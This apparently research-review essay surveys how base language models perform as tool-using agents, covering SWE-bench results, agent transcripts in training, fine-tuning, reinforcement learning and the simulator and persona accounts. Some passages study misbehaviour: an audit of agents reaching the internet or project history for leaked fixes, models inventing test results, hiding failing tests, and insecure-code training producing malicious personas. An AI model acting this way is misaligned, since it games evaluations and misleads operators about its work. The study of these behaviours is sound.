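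Qwen3.5-35B solved 4.33% of the tasks with JSON and 33% with the mixed format, a gap far too large to be luck. JSON is a strict notation for data that many post-trained models use to call tools. The model has to put its thought and its command into quoted fields and escape every line break and quotation mark inside them, and one missing character can make the whole step unreadable. Anyone who had tested the base model only with JSON would have concluded that it could hardly act at all. The format may also have contributed to davinci-002's score of zero in METR's tests, though such a weak model might well have failed with any format.

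Without any borrowed opening steps, the two models still solved 24% and 28% of the tasks. The borrowed steps therefore can't be why ASAP's results conflict with Yu and colleagues' claim that base models score near zero on full software repair. The format and the choice of models must account for much of the difference.

The other disagreement is over how much an agent depends on examples that match its task. The tuned models in ReAct's household game depended on them, but Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo apparently don't need a matching example for software repair. The most natural explanation is that their pretraining data already contained many examples of such work, so the result may not extend to tasks that are rare in that data.

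The opening still added nine points to Qwen's score and 14 to MiMo's, a third of MiMo's total. Part of the gain comes from showing the model what a step looks like, and part must come from a stronger model having already chosen which files to look at. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Openings written by a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, changed no score by more than three points, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular set of openings. The figures of 24% and 28% are better estimates of what a base model can do by itself than the headline scores.

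*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* calls agent benchmarks unreliable before post-training, which is understandable given how far the format alone can move a score. Indirect measures don't look any better, though. The paper tried several on NVIDIA's own base models, including how well a model could work out the contents of a file after a long series of edits. These measures improved as training went on, but they didn't track the results after post-training closely enough to guide decisions. This finding is at least as much a reason to doubt exam questions like APTBench's as to doubt actual runs.

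Others avoid the problem by training the model a little first, though it is then no longer a base model. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned two base models on successful runs by Kimi-K2 before putting them into OpenHands. Qwen2.5-72B then solved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified in an average run, and GLM-4.5-Air solved 35.2%. These scores are close to what ASAP got from MiMo and Qwen3.5-35B without any training, but the fine-tuned models are older, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fine-tuning added.

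### The same models after post-training

The early comparisons of base and tuned models were unfair because they used prompts written for the tuned ones. Qin and colleagues gave each version a suitable prompt, running the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 with ASAP and the post-trained versions with the original SWE-agent scaffold. All figures are percentages.

| | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
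|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (pass@1) | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
| Made a valid edit to the source code | 69.99 | 79.41 | 62.12 | 96.34 |
| Ran tests | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
| Produced an empty patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |
| Changed exactly the same files as the reference fix | 44.92 | 61.05 | 57.42 | 72.09 |

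The two versions ran under different protocols, so the differences don't cleanly measure the effect of post-training, and Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. The base models were given a stronger model's first three steps and a hint against empty submissions, which probably makes the table understate the effect of post-training. However, the 30-step limit may have cut off some base-model runs that were still making progress.

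Both base models ran tests in most of their runs, but after a test failed, they made a valid new edit only about 30% of the time. The post-trained versions did so about twice as often. A model can learn to run tests after an edit from almost any record of programming. To respond to a failure, it has to work out what the error message implies about that particular edit, which it can't copy from a familiar pattern. The base models seem to have learned a programmer's routine better than the reasons for it, though they revised their work more often than they would have by blindly imitating the routine.

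Qwen's base version solved 34.23% of its tasks but explicitly submitted its work in only 20.57% of its runs. Many runs must therefore have ended some other way, for instance at the step limit, with a correct fix already in the files, and the evaluation gave credit for it. At least about 40% of Qwen's successes, and at least 29% of MiMo's, came from runs in which the model never declared that it had finished.

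So in many of these successes, the model didn't stop on its own, and the scaffold ended the run. PaLM-540B had the opposite problem in the kitchen and often ended a plan too soon. In both cases the model could take sensible steps but didn't recognise when it had reached the goal. Failing to stop does no harm in a benchmark that inspects the files after 30 steps, but in ordinary use an agent that carries on after a correct fix may undo it or change something else.

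Post-training didn't fully fix this in Qwen, whose post-trained version submitted explicitly in only about half of its runs. MiMo's post-trained version did so in 89% and almost never produced an empty patch. Xiaomi's post-training of MiMo included large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks, which would directly reward a model for finishing.

Empty patches explain more of the gap between the base and post-trained versions for MiMo than for Qwen. MiMo's base version succeeded in about 58% of the runs in which it changed something. If it had kept that rate while leaving as few patches empty as the post-trained version, it would have solved about 57% of the tasks, closing roughly half of the 36-point gap. This estimate is probably too high, because the tasks on which it changed nothing were probably harder than the rest. The same calculation for Qwen closes only about a quarter of a smaller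 gap, so most of that gap came from repairs that failed.

### Acting too readily and failing to act

The failures support this. Qin and colleagues categorized both base models' results on the 100-task subset, again with three runs per task.

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99 of 300 | 126 of 300 |
| Empty patch | 73 of 300 | 101 of 300 |
| Changed something, but failed | 128 of 300 | 73 of 300 |
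| Success rate when it changed something | 43.6% | 63.3% |
| Ended by the scaffold for repetition | 9 of 300 | 24 of 300 |
| Failed patches that broke working features | 44 | 20 |
| Failed patches that left the product's own code unchanged | 19 | 5 |
| Median size of a failed patch | 16 lines | 11 lines |

When Qin and colleagues read Qwen's failed patches, they repeatedly found edits in the wrong layer of the program, fixes that covered only part of the required behaviour, and changes that were broader than necessary. Suppose that a calendar program shows the wrong date for events near midnight because one function ignores the time zone. A typical failure by Qwen would be to change the date-handling code that the whole program shares, which fixes the example in the bug report but makes reminders arrive an hour late.

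MiMo was more likely to find the right function, open it, search for other places that use it, search again with slightly different words, and run out of chances without having edited anything. When it did make an edit, the edit tended to be small and correct. Its higher success rate may be partly due to selection, since a model that edits only when the answer is fairly clear will be right more often.

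The pass@1 scores barely show this difference. With SWE-agent, the two models were less than four points apart on the full 500 tasks. On the subset, however, Qwen broke something that had previously worked in about 15% of all its runs, compared with about 7% for MiMo. An operator who reviews every patch might prefer Qwen, because a flawed attempt is often a useful start. If nobody reviews the patches, an agent that stalls is usually less of a problem than one that confidently makes a wrong edit.

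These profiles come from two models, one scaffold and one set of openings, so they shouldn't be read as stable characters. MiMo's hesitation might differ considerably if the borrowed steps ended with an edit rather than more exploration, since three steps of searching in the prompt may lead a base model to predict a fourth.

### Attempts to reach the internet

The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so the original discussion and the accepted fix are usually online. An agent with internet access could look up the answer instead of working it out. Qin and colleagues scanned the commands in 4,000 runs by each of the six base models to see how often they tried to do this.

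| Model | Runs with attempted network access | Apparently seeking the solution | Seeking documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 86 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B-Base | 25 | 5 | 8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| All (24,000 runs) | 144 (0.60%) | 17 (0.07%) | 41 (0.17%) |

Looking for the solution added at most 0.23 points to any model's pass@1, even assuming that every run that seemed to do this succeeded only because of it.

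The two weakest models made 111 of the 144 attempts, which suggests that looking up the answer is not a strategy that only capable models discover. Weak models probably try more kinds of command in general, some of which happen to use the network.

The audit is encouraging but narrow evidence about safety. Going outside the project's files could have helped the models, and they very rarely tried to. However, every prompt opened with three steps by an agent working on its assigned task, and programmers in the pretraining data mostly fix bugs by editing code, so a base model continuing such a log is unlikely to do anything else. The audit didn't test other openings, which could lead to different behaviour.

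Qin and colleagues' scan also covered only the network, so it would have missed a base model that found the fix in the project's history. A copy of a project often contains its history of changes, and an agent can sometimes find the later fix there without going online. When the NVIDIA researchers collected runs by existing agents as training data for *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, they filtered out solutions that had leaked through the project's history as well as those looked up on the internet.

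## Agent transcripts in pretraining and light fine-tuning

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base repaired several times as many software bugs as the older Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, although the two models are about the same size. A likely reason for gaps like this is that developers have started training models on agent transcripts before post-training. Outsiders can't check this on Qwen's models because they only have the finished versions. But Qin and colleagues had nine checkpoints of a model they had trained themselves, some saved before they added agent transcripts to the training data and some after.

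### Nine checkpoints of one model

Their model has about 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token, like the older Qwen model. They trained it in five stages.

| Stage | Training data | Context length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General text | 8,000 |
| 2 | Higher-quality text, with questions and answers and instructions | 8,000 |
| 3 | Agent transcripts added | 32,000 |
| 4 | Agent transcripts continued | 128,000 |
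| 5 | Agent transcripts continued | 256,000 |

Qin and colleagues ran each checkpoint eight times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using ASAP as they had for the open models.

At the end of the first stage, the scaffold could parse 89% of the model's turns, and 80% of its tool calls were valid. The second stage raised these figures to 99% and 97%. In a run of 30 calls, that would reduce the number of invalid calls from about six to about one. The model reached these rates without any agent transcripts, but it solved only 10.15% of the tasks. In nearly two-thirds of its runs, it produced no patch that could be applied to the code. Inability to operate the tools can't be the main reason this checkpoint failed, although Yu and colleagues say that is why base models fail at full software repair.

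After the third stage, the model solved 27.30% of the tasks. It got stuck in repetitive loops much less often and produced a usable patch in 64% of its runs, up from 36%. The share of usable patches that solved the task also rose, from about 28% to about 43%. If that share had stayed the same, the model would have solved only about 18% of the tasks. A little over half of the gain therefore came from better patches, which means the model did more than learn to edit files more readily.

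Three-quarters of the improvement had occurred by two-thirds of the way through the third stage, when the score was 22.95%. The fourth and fifth stages raised it to 29.95% and then 30.65%, although both added more transcripts and a much longer context.

### Transcripts or a longer context

The transcripts may not explain all of the jump from 10% to 27%, because the third stage also quadrupled the context length, which could matter a lot on its own. ASAP allows a single observation of up to 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens. If a model has only trained on stretches of 8,000 tokens, printing one large file can take it far beyond the lengths it has seen. Qin and colleagues used YaRN, which adjusts how a model handles word positions so that it can take longer inputs, but a model that can take a long input won't necessarily use it well. If it loses track of a function it looked at ten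 steps ago, the failure will look much like not knowing how to repair software.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the two changes were made at the same time. Separating their effects would require training the second-stage checkpoint further at 32,000 tokens without transcripts, then running the same tests.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports a similar comparison on a different model. NVIDIA took a 30-billion-parameter base model, also trained with a context of 8,000 tokens, and gave it 100 billion tokens of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. In one version, about a tenth of the data was agent transcripts and most of the rest was material such as code repositories and records of proposed changes. The other version left out the transcripts. Both used a context of 256,000 tokens. NVIDIA then fine-tuned both versions and the original model on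 identical agent data, with a short budget of 33 billion tokens and a full budget of 100 billion. These are the pass@1 scores, in per cent.

| Before fine-tuning | Verified, short | Verified, full | Multilingual, short | Multilingual, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No midtraining | 57.1 | 59.7 | 48.6 | 55.9 |
| Midtraining without transcripts | 56.1 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 57.1 |
| Midtraining with transcripts | 57.9 | 63.5 | 56.8 | 59.6 |

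"Multilingual" is a version of SWE-bench with more programming languages. Midtraining without transcripts made hardly any difference on either benchmark, even though it greatly lengthened the context and added a lot of code. Scores were higher with transcripts in all four columns, by 1.8 to 8.4 points. Terminal-Bench scores were also higher with transcripts after full fine-tuning, but those results were noisier.

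This makes it more likely that the transcripts accounted for much of the effect of Qin and colleagues' third stage. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because NVIDIA tested its models only after fine-tuning them on billions of tokens of agent data. The fine-tuning could have made up for some of what the version without transcripts lacked, including practice with long inputs. Transcripts and context might both have much larger effects in a base model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

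### Continual pretraining on agent data

A year before these experiments, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba had used much more agent data to build AgentFounder, an agent for web research. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the model that solved only 7% of the repair tasks, on about 200 billion more tokens with a context of 32,000 tokens, then on about 100 billion with a context of 128,000.

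Real web searches on that scale would have been very expensive, so they had language models write much of the data without running any tools. One example starts from news items about the Louvre's 2024 visitor numbers, a 2023 bedbug outbreak in Paris, and aircraft orders at the 2025 Paris air show. A model turned these into a riddle that never names the city and asks which buyer placed firm orders for as many aircraft as it took options on. The answer is Riyadh Air. For questions like this, a model then wrote an analysis and a first tool call. Since the facts behind each question were known, another model could judge whether the proposed step was likely to find them. In a check, filtering by these judgments raised the share of correct examples from 50% to 82%.

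Su and colleagues also reused old agent runs, including failed ones. At every step, a model wrote several alternatives to the agent's action, and a program shuffled them together with the original. The text then gives the agent's choice and its real result. It states whether the run was correct only at the end. With four alternatives at each of ten steps, one old run becomes a document with 50 possible actions. Oddly, in a failed run, the model being trained has to predict the agent's bad choices before it reaches the statement that the run failed.

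To test AgentFounder's base model, the AgentFounder paper fine-tuned both it and the original base model on three datasets. The table shows the change in pass@1, in per cent, from the original model to AgentFounder's.

| Fine-tuning data | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 26.9 → 31.4 | 29.8 → 35.6 | 67.0 → 72.8 | 23.5 → 30.4 |
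| Set B | 28.6 → 39.9 | 35.6 → 43.3 | 71.8 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 31.5 |
| Set C | 24.5 → 38.8 | 36.7 → 44.3 | 68.9 → 71.8 | 27.9 → 28.9 |

BrowseComp contains questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions. The extra pretraining raised scores in all 12 comparisons, by about six points on average. The individual gains aren't very stable. GAIA had only 103 questions here, so its smallest gain amounts to a single question. In a separate test with set A, a version trained on just 50 billion tokens scored 35.5% on the English BrowseComp, higher than the 31.4% in the table.

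As Su and colleagues increased the extra training on agent data from zero to 315 billion tokens, the average pass@3 after fine-tuning rose from 54.2% to 62.2%. Almost half of that gain came from the first 15 billion tokens. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), which describes a small model with a similar training stage, also found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. It measured this on the base model, using the exam questions of APTBench. Scores on most of the agent benchmarks it tried after post-training improved as well.

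Su and colleagues didn't compare AgentFounder with a model trained on the same amount of ordinary text, so some of its gain may come from extra knowledge rather than from training on agent data. They also didn't run the base version in a tool-use loop without fine-tuning. Their results are good evidence that agent data has an effect that lasts through later fine-tuning, but don't show how well the base model could have acted by itself.

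### What "base" can mean in 2026

PaLM-540B cannot have trained on ReAct transcripts, because it was trained before ReAct existed. A base model from 2026 may have trained on a million agent runs. Both fit the usual definition of a base model, since training on transcripts is still next-token prediction, but they provide very different evidence about what pretraining alone can produce.

Developers have practical reasons to add transcripts at this point. Whole repositories and long agent runs don't fit into the short documents of ordinary pretraining, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports that very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. The paper discloses NVIDIA's mixture in detail and summarises what other developers have published about theirs.

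| Model | Disclosed training between pretraining and post-training |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (NVIDIA) | Up to 500 billion tokens, 10% of them agent transcripts |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Trillions of tokens, including repositories and agent transcripts |
| GLM-5 | About 1.55 trillion tokens, including 160 billion of software-engineering data |
| Kimi-Dev | About 150 billion tokens of code changes and synthetic agent interactions |

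NVIDIA's collection holds over a million runs with 30 million tool calls, from more than ten scaffolds, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. According to the paper, developers of the other models rarely explain how they built, filtered or weighted the data. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which trains on broad synthetic transcripts and runs from real development environments, likewise calls this kind of training "critically underexplored".

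At least one of the six open models in the software tests may have been trained on agent transcripts. Su and colleagues note that GLM-4.5's developers used synthetic agent transcripts in midtraining. The word "base" in a model's name doesn't indicate whether the model comes from before or after midtraining. If GLM-4.5-Base comes from after it, then transcripts don't guarantee competence, because the model did worse than a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters.

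Some of this training also stops treating every token alike. For agent transcripts, NVIDIA adds a mask to the usual pretraining objective,

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for text the agent wrote and 0 for text the environment returned. The model still has observations in its context, but it gets no practice at writing them. A model trained this way is probably less inclined to invent the results of its own commands. NVIDIA found that removing the mask made results worse after fine-tuning. *SWE-Universe* (2026) takes the opposite view and trains a Qwen3-Next model on transcripts without any mask, so that it also learns to predict how a software environment responds.

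The transcripts also matter for the proposal to keep base models as safer advisers. They often come from post-trained agents, some of which were trained with reinforcement learning to bring about outcomes. A base model trained on these transcripts still predicts text, but the text it has learned to predict includes a lot of competent, outcome-seeking behaviour. Anyone making the proposal would need to know what was in the training data.

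### Fine-tuning on successful runs

Developers can also add transcripts after pretraining, with a tiny fraction of the compute. In 2022, Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 ReAct runs that had reached the right answer on HotpotQA and fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM on them. Prompting alone had worked badly on these smaller models. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

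A model generated the 3,000 transcripts used for fine-tuning, prompted with the six handwritten examples in the ReAct prompt for HotpotQA. If PaLM-540B produced them at its usual success rate of 27.4%, it needed about 11,000 attempts to get 3,000 successes. The fine-tuning then went through the full set about 85 times.

Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples of the other prompting methods, and fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs or on reasoning without tools worked much worse. They argue that those examples mainly teach a model to memorise facts, which may be wrong or irrelevant to the next question, while examples with searches teach it how to find facts. The training runs fit this explanation, since models with tools kept improving for thousands of steps while models without tools soon got worse. These experiments used only one dataset and one very simple search tool,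 so the 8-billion-parameter model had learned a narrow routine rather than become a generally better agent.

Qin and colleagues lightly fine-tuned four of the open models from 2026, using the same 70,000-example recipe for each. They then ran each fine-tuned model three times on all 500 repair tasks in SWE-agent. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, fine-tuned | Pass@8, base | Pass@3, fine-tuned |
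|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 18.70 | 23.00 | 31.60 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 19.60 | 24.20 | 31.80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 24.60 | 46.60 | 37.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 37.47 | 56.20 | 53.20 |

The two weakest models more than doubled their scores, while the two Qwen3.5 models gained only about three points each. The weak models solved more tasks in three attempts after fine-tuning than in eight attempts before it. So besides becoming more reliable on tasks they could already sometimes solve, they also solved some that their base versions had failed eight times in a row.

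One explanation for the small gains among the strongest models is that the Qwen3.5 models had already learned in pretraining most of what they could learn from 70,000 examples. They still had room to improve, because Qwen's post-trained version of the 35-billion-parameter model solved 49.40%, and light fine-tuning closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base model and that version. The examples may have been too few or too easy for a model that was already fairly good.

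The small gains understate the effect of fine-tuning, because the base models were given borrowed opening steps and the fine-tuned models seem to have run in SWE-agent without them. Those steps added nine points to the larger Qwen3.5 model's score on the 100-task subset, so fine-tuning looks considerably more useful when compared with a base model without them. It also enabled all four models to work in an unmodified scaffold.

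Fine-tuning left the ranking of the four models unchanged. Qin and colleagues cautiously call this a consistency check, and they are right to be cautious. Gemma4 and Qwen3-30B were almost tied both before and after fine-tuning, so the result shows only that three levels of ability that were already far apart stayed in the same order.

A much smaller set of examples can also help if each one is long. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a 47% relative gain on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, from fine-tuning on only 239 runs, which averaged 116 tool calls each. However, the model was GLM-4.6, which its developers had already post-trained into a working agent, so the result doesn't show how few examples a base model would need to become one.

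### Reinforcement learning from a base model

All of these methods need transcripts of successful agents. Reinforcement learning doesn't, because the model generates its own runs and a program rewards the ones that succeed. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Qwen2.5 models in a loop with a search engine, starting some training runs from base models and others from instruction-tuned versions.

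The prompt describes the tags for thoughts, searches and answers in a few sentences and then gives the question, with no worked example. When the model closes a search tag, the scaffold runs the query and inserts the results. If an output contains neither a search nor an answer, the scaffold adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets the model continue. Unlike METR's reminder to davinci-002, which reads as a message from a user, this correction reads as the agent's own next thought, so it suits a base model.

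The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer. Training increases

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where EM is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the second term penalises the model $\pi_\theta$ for moving too far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As in NVIDIA's midtraining, a mask excludes the retrieved text, so that the training only adjusts the model's own words.

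One of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues used compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose a base model makes five attempts and one is correct. The average reward is 0.2, so the correct attempt is 0.8 above average, and training makes all of its steps more likely, including its searches. The other four are 0.2 below average and become less likely. If all five fail, they are all average and the model learns nothing from the question. A base model therefore has to succeed occasionally for this training to work, so its pass@k score is more relevant than its pass@1 to how it will perform after training.

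The Qwen2.5 base models evidently succeeded often enough. Jin and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions started out better and learned faster, but the base models reached similar levels by the end of training. At 14 billion parameters, the base model finished ahead, with an average score of 47.9% against 43.3%.

*ReSearch* (2025) reports the opposite for the end result. It also used reinforcement learning in a search loop, without fine-tuning on transcripts first, and started from base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned models finished with better scores at both sizes and on every benchmark. The two studies used different training questions and model sizes, and either difference could explain the disagreement. In both studies, a base model and a reward for correct answers were enough to produce an agent that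 searches over several steps, so instruction tuning isn't necessary. Both tasks are fairly short, though, and a base model attempting hours of work might almost never earn its first reward.

### Predicting agents from simple tests

If small changes in training can move an agent's score this much, developers would like to predict the score a model will reach. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) argue that developers can predict much of this from ordinary benchmarks. They collected the scores of 77 base models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that three underlying numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself.

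They then used these numbers to predict harder tasks. If $S_m$ is the list of three numbers for model $m$, the predicted error is

$$E_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $h$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the formula to weaker models. The S-shaped curve means that a model's agent score can stay near zero for a long time as its general ability improves and then rise quickly, without anything sudden happening underneath.

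For agents, Ruan and colleagues used AgentBench and a similar collection called AgentBoard. They fitted the formula to the weaker models and predicted the scores of the top tenth, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, even though the strongest model in the fit scored more than ten points below the models being predicted. Programming ability had a large weight in both fits. But three successful predictions are limited evidence for a general law, and all the models here were instruction-tuned. The result shows that an agent's score follows from its simpler abilities once post-training has taught it to use the tools, a skill that a base model may lack.

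*PACE* (2026) tested the idea more broadly. It uses a model's answers to 100 questions from ordinary benchmarks to predict its scores on four agent benchmarks, with that model left out when the predictor is fitted. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, and they correctly ranked 84% of model pairs. On SWE-bench Verified, they ranked only 79% of pairs correctly even though the average error was about two points, probably because the models' scores were so close that small errors could swap their order.

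Such predictions work best between models that differ widely in general ability. They are less useful for tracking one model through training, where the data may change its behaviour as an agent without changing much else. Qin and colleagues compared their agent scores with an average over their usual pretraining benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. In the second stage, the last third of training raised the usual average by 2.31 points and the agent score by only 0.73. In the last third of the third stage, with transcripts in the data, the usual average rose by 0.09 points and the agent score by 4.35. A developer who watched only the usual benchmarks would have concluded that training had stalled, even though the model was becoming noticeably better as an agent.

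## Whether an imitated agent holds to its goal

A base model in a tool-use loop can open a file, edit it and run the tests, apparently in pursuit of a goal. But pretraining only adjusted the model to predict text, so it isn't obvious what is pursuing the goal or how long the pursuit will last. One answer, from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, is to separate the model, which the essay calls a simulator, from the character in its text, which it calls a simulacrum. The simulator is a fixed rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. A programmer in that text can have a goal without it being a goal of the rule, just as people's goals aren't goals of the laws of physics.

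In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) credit the idea to several earlier writers, including janus; Andreas (2022), who described language models as models of agents; and Shanahan and colleagues (2023), who described conversation with a language model as role play. To illustrate it, Marks and colleagues had the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, complete a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's ending, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent David's ambition, but it doesn't need to be ambitious itself.

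Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, build on Andreas and put the idea into a formula. If $c$ is the context and $u$ is the next thing somebody writes, then

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz,$$

where $z$ is the hidden state of the writer, such as beliefs, emotions and goals. The formula describes human text, and a well-trained base model approximates it. Documents don't come with $z$ written on them, so the model has to infer it from the context. In a tool-use loop, $u$ is the next action and the agent's goal is part of $z$.

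### What follows for a goal

If this is right, an imitated agent has a goal only as long as the text makes that goal likely. Suppose that two kinds of log fit a prompt about a software bug. In one ($z_1$), the programmer works on the bug until it is fixed. In the other ($z_2$), the programmer gets distracted and tidies up unrelated code. After each action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$, the odds change by Bayes' rule:

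$$\frac{p(z_1 \mid c_{t+1})}{p(z_2 \mid c_{t+1})} = \frac{p(z_1 \mid c_t)}{p(z_2 \mid c_t)} \times \frac{p(a_t, o_t \mid c_t, z_1)}{p(a_t, o_t \mid c_t, z_2)}.$$

Suppose the odds start at 19 to 1 that the log is about fixing the bug rather than tidying up, a probability of 95%. If each of the next five steps is twice as likely in a log about tidying up, the odds fall to 19 to 32, or a probability of 37%. This can happen even if every step is compatible with fixing the bug. Correcting a typo along the way is normal when fixing a bug, but it is slightly more typical of tidying up. A written thought such as "the date is still wrong, so I need to check the time zone" would raise the odds that the log is about the bug.

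If the model's predictions were perfect, its own sampling wouldn't cause this kind of drift on average. As long as actions and observations occur as often as the model predicts, the probability of the bug-fixing log, averaged over many runs, stays at 95%. Individual runs settle into one log or the other, so about one in twenty ends in tidying. A higher rate requires unexpected observations or errors in the model's predictions, and both are common in practice.

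A long stretch of good work is also less reassuring than it seems. After thirty steps of steady debugging, the model could still be imitating a log in which the programmer gives up at step 31, because up to that point the log would look the same as one in which the programmer keeps going. Marks and colleagues raise a similar possibility for chat assistants, where the model might be continuing a story in which a helpful AI later becomes corrupt, even though the character has no such plan at the start.

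Pretraining can't reward a base model for protecting a character's goal, because the model's outputs during pretraining never affect which text comes next. If a new line in the context gives the agent a different task, the most likely continuation may be a log of the agent doing that task.

The results from ReAct's household game are consistent with this, since editing PaLM-540B's thoughts was enough to turn a failing run into a successful one. But the model scored lower when its thoughts only restated the goal, which suggests that to stay effective, an agent also needs text that helps it work out the next step.

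### Whether "simulator" adds anything

Critics have objected to the simulator idea since the essay appeared. A commenter on the forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* cites Habryka, who considered the core thesis wrong, and Turner, who said that talk of models "simulating stuff" isn't useful and can give a false sense of understanding.

In one of Habryka's examples, a web page prints a hash and then the text it came from. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and nobody can feasibly turn it back into the text. The writer had the text before the hash, but a model predicting the page is given the hash first, so it can't predict the text by repeating the writer's steps. More generally, predicting a document can be a very different task from writing it, and a model may do it by methods that don't resemble the writer's thinking at all.

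This rules out a literal reading, in which the network contains a working copy of the writer's mind. A weaker reading is still possible, in which the text evolves and the network only supplies the rule for the next step. In reply to Habryka, Zack M. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward in time. He still thought the essay had captured the most surprising development in AI of the previous few years.

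*Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* recommends dropping the word "simulator" and asking directly what next token the model would predict. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* gives a case where this works better. A model was asked to review films that don't exist, in the voices of characters known for their honesty. An honest character would admit to not having heard of the film, but the model wrote the reviews, presumably because people who write film reviews have nearly always seen the film.

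Invented observations in a tool-use loop are a similar case. A model imitating an honest programmer may still make up a test result, because in a programmer's log a result usually follows the command to run the test. An operator who relied on the programmer's honesty would not expect this.

The simulator account is also hard to refute. If an agent abandons its task, a defender can always say that the model was imitating someone who abandons tasks. Marks and colleagues give an example that partly helps, a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have had some other purpose, such as hiding a message in the digits. Researchers could try to separate the first two explanations for a base-model agent's mistakes by changing the prompt. If the same model acts better when the log opens with expert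 work, its earlier mistakes came partly from the character it was imitating. ASAP raised scores this way with borrowed opening steps, though those steps also contained useful information about the files.

The two vocabularies lead to almost the same expectations about goals. "Simulacrum" is a convenient name for a pattern in the text that can stay stable over many steps, and it makes clear that the pattern can end while the model continues. It doesn't explain how the network produces the pattern.

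### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend the idea to chat assistants. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, so its traits largely determine what the system does.

This view helps make sense of some odd experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, it also began to produce text expressing a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly puts security holes in others' code is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training made a malicious Assistant more likely. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the broader effect disappeared, because supplying the code was then evidence only that the Assistant followed instructions.

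A base model hasn't been through this refinement, so the prompt alone has to select the character. Anything in the context that reveals the agent's character could therefore change its later actions. If the agent has already hidden a failing test earlier in the log, that is evidence of a dishonest programmer, and a base model might continue with more dishonesty. This would be a real change of goal, caused by one line of text. For base models in tool-use loops, this effect is still only a prediction.

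The persona selection model leaves open whether the character is the only source of goals. One extreme view is that the network has alien goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate view, in which a simple "router" mechanism switches between characters and could serve a goal that no character has. They are unsure which view is right for post-trained models. They say people typically assume that a base model's network has no agency of its own.

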